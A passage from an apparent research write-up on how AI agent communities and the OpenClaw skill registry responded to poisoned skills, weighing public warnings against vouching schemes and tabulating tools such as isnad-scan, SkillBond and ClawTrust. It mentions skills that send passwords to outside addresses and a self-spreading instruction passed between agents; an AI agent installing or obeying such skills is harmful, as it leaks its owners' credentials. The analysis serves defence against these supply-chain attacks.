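Public warnings are also easier to check than assurances that a skill is safe. If eudaemon_0 says that a skill sends passwords to an outside address, another reviewer can look for the line that does it. One accurate warning is enough, even if it comes from an unknown account. Someone who vouches for a skill is claiming that none of its files contain anything harmful, and nobody else can confirm that without repeating most of the audit. Communities would therefore do better to concentrate on specific, checkable warnings.

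Publishing detection rules makes such checks easier. Honest authors could see why a rule had flagged their skills, and other agents could add cases it had missed. The growth of a self-spreading instruction stops once enough agents resist it, so the community can slow it without warning everyone. But the warning would have to change how the warned agents act, and neither forum study measured whether it does.

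Public attention can also pressure a registry's maintainers. OpenClaw announced VirusTotal scanning eight days after eudaemon_0's post, and its later Skill Cards resemble the proposed permission manifests. There is no evidence that the agents' warnings caused either change, and the discovery of hundreds of ClawHavoc skills in between is a more obvious explanation. Still, the agents had identified the right problem and may have added to the pressure.

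### Did anyone build and use a vouching scheme?

Developers built several of the things the agents had asked for, but there is little sign that owners used them. The skills.sh page for *isnad-scan* showed one weekly install in April 2026. The 3,800 GitHub stars on the same page were for the whole repository of OpenClaw skills. The scanner's author calls it part of a larger "ISNAD Protocol", but the skill only scans files and doesn't record who vouches for them.

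A separate project, also called Isnad, signs skills and verifies the signatures. Its listing on helpwanted-dev, a site for projects looking for volunteers, showed no stars, no copies and a last update on 2 February, three days after the warning.

| Project | What it offers | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| *isnad-scan* | Pattern scanning | One weekly install in April |
| Isnad | Signatures for skills | No stars or copies in the listing |
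| SkillBond | Deposits that publishers can lose | Runs on a test network |
| ClawTrust | Reputation scores and bonds | Runs on test networks |
| *Grading the Narrators* | Graded chains for factual claims | Open code and an evaluation, but not for skills |

These listings give only a partial picture, because an owner can install a scanner without going through skills.sh, and a company could run a private vouching scheme that outsiders can't see. But there is no public evidence that a chain of vouchers has kept a poisoned skill off anyone's machine.
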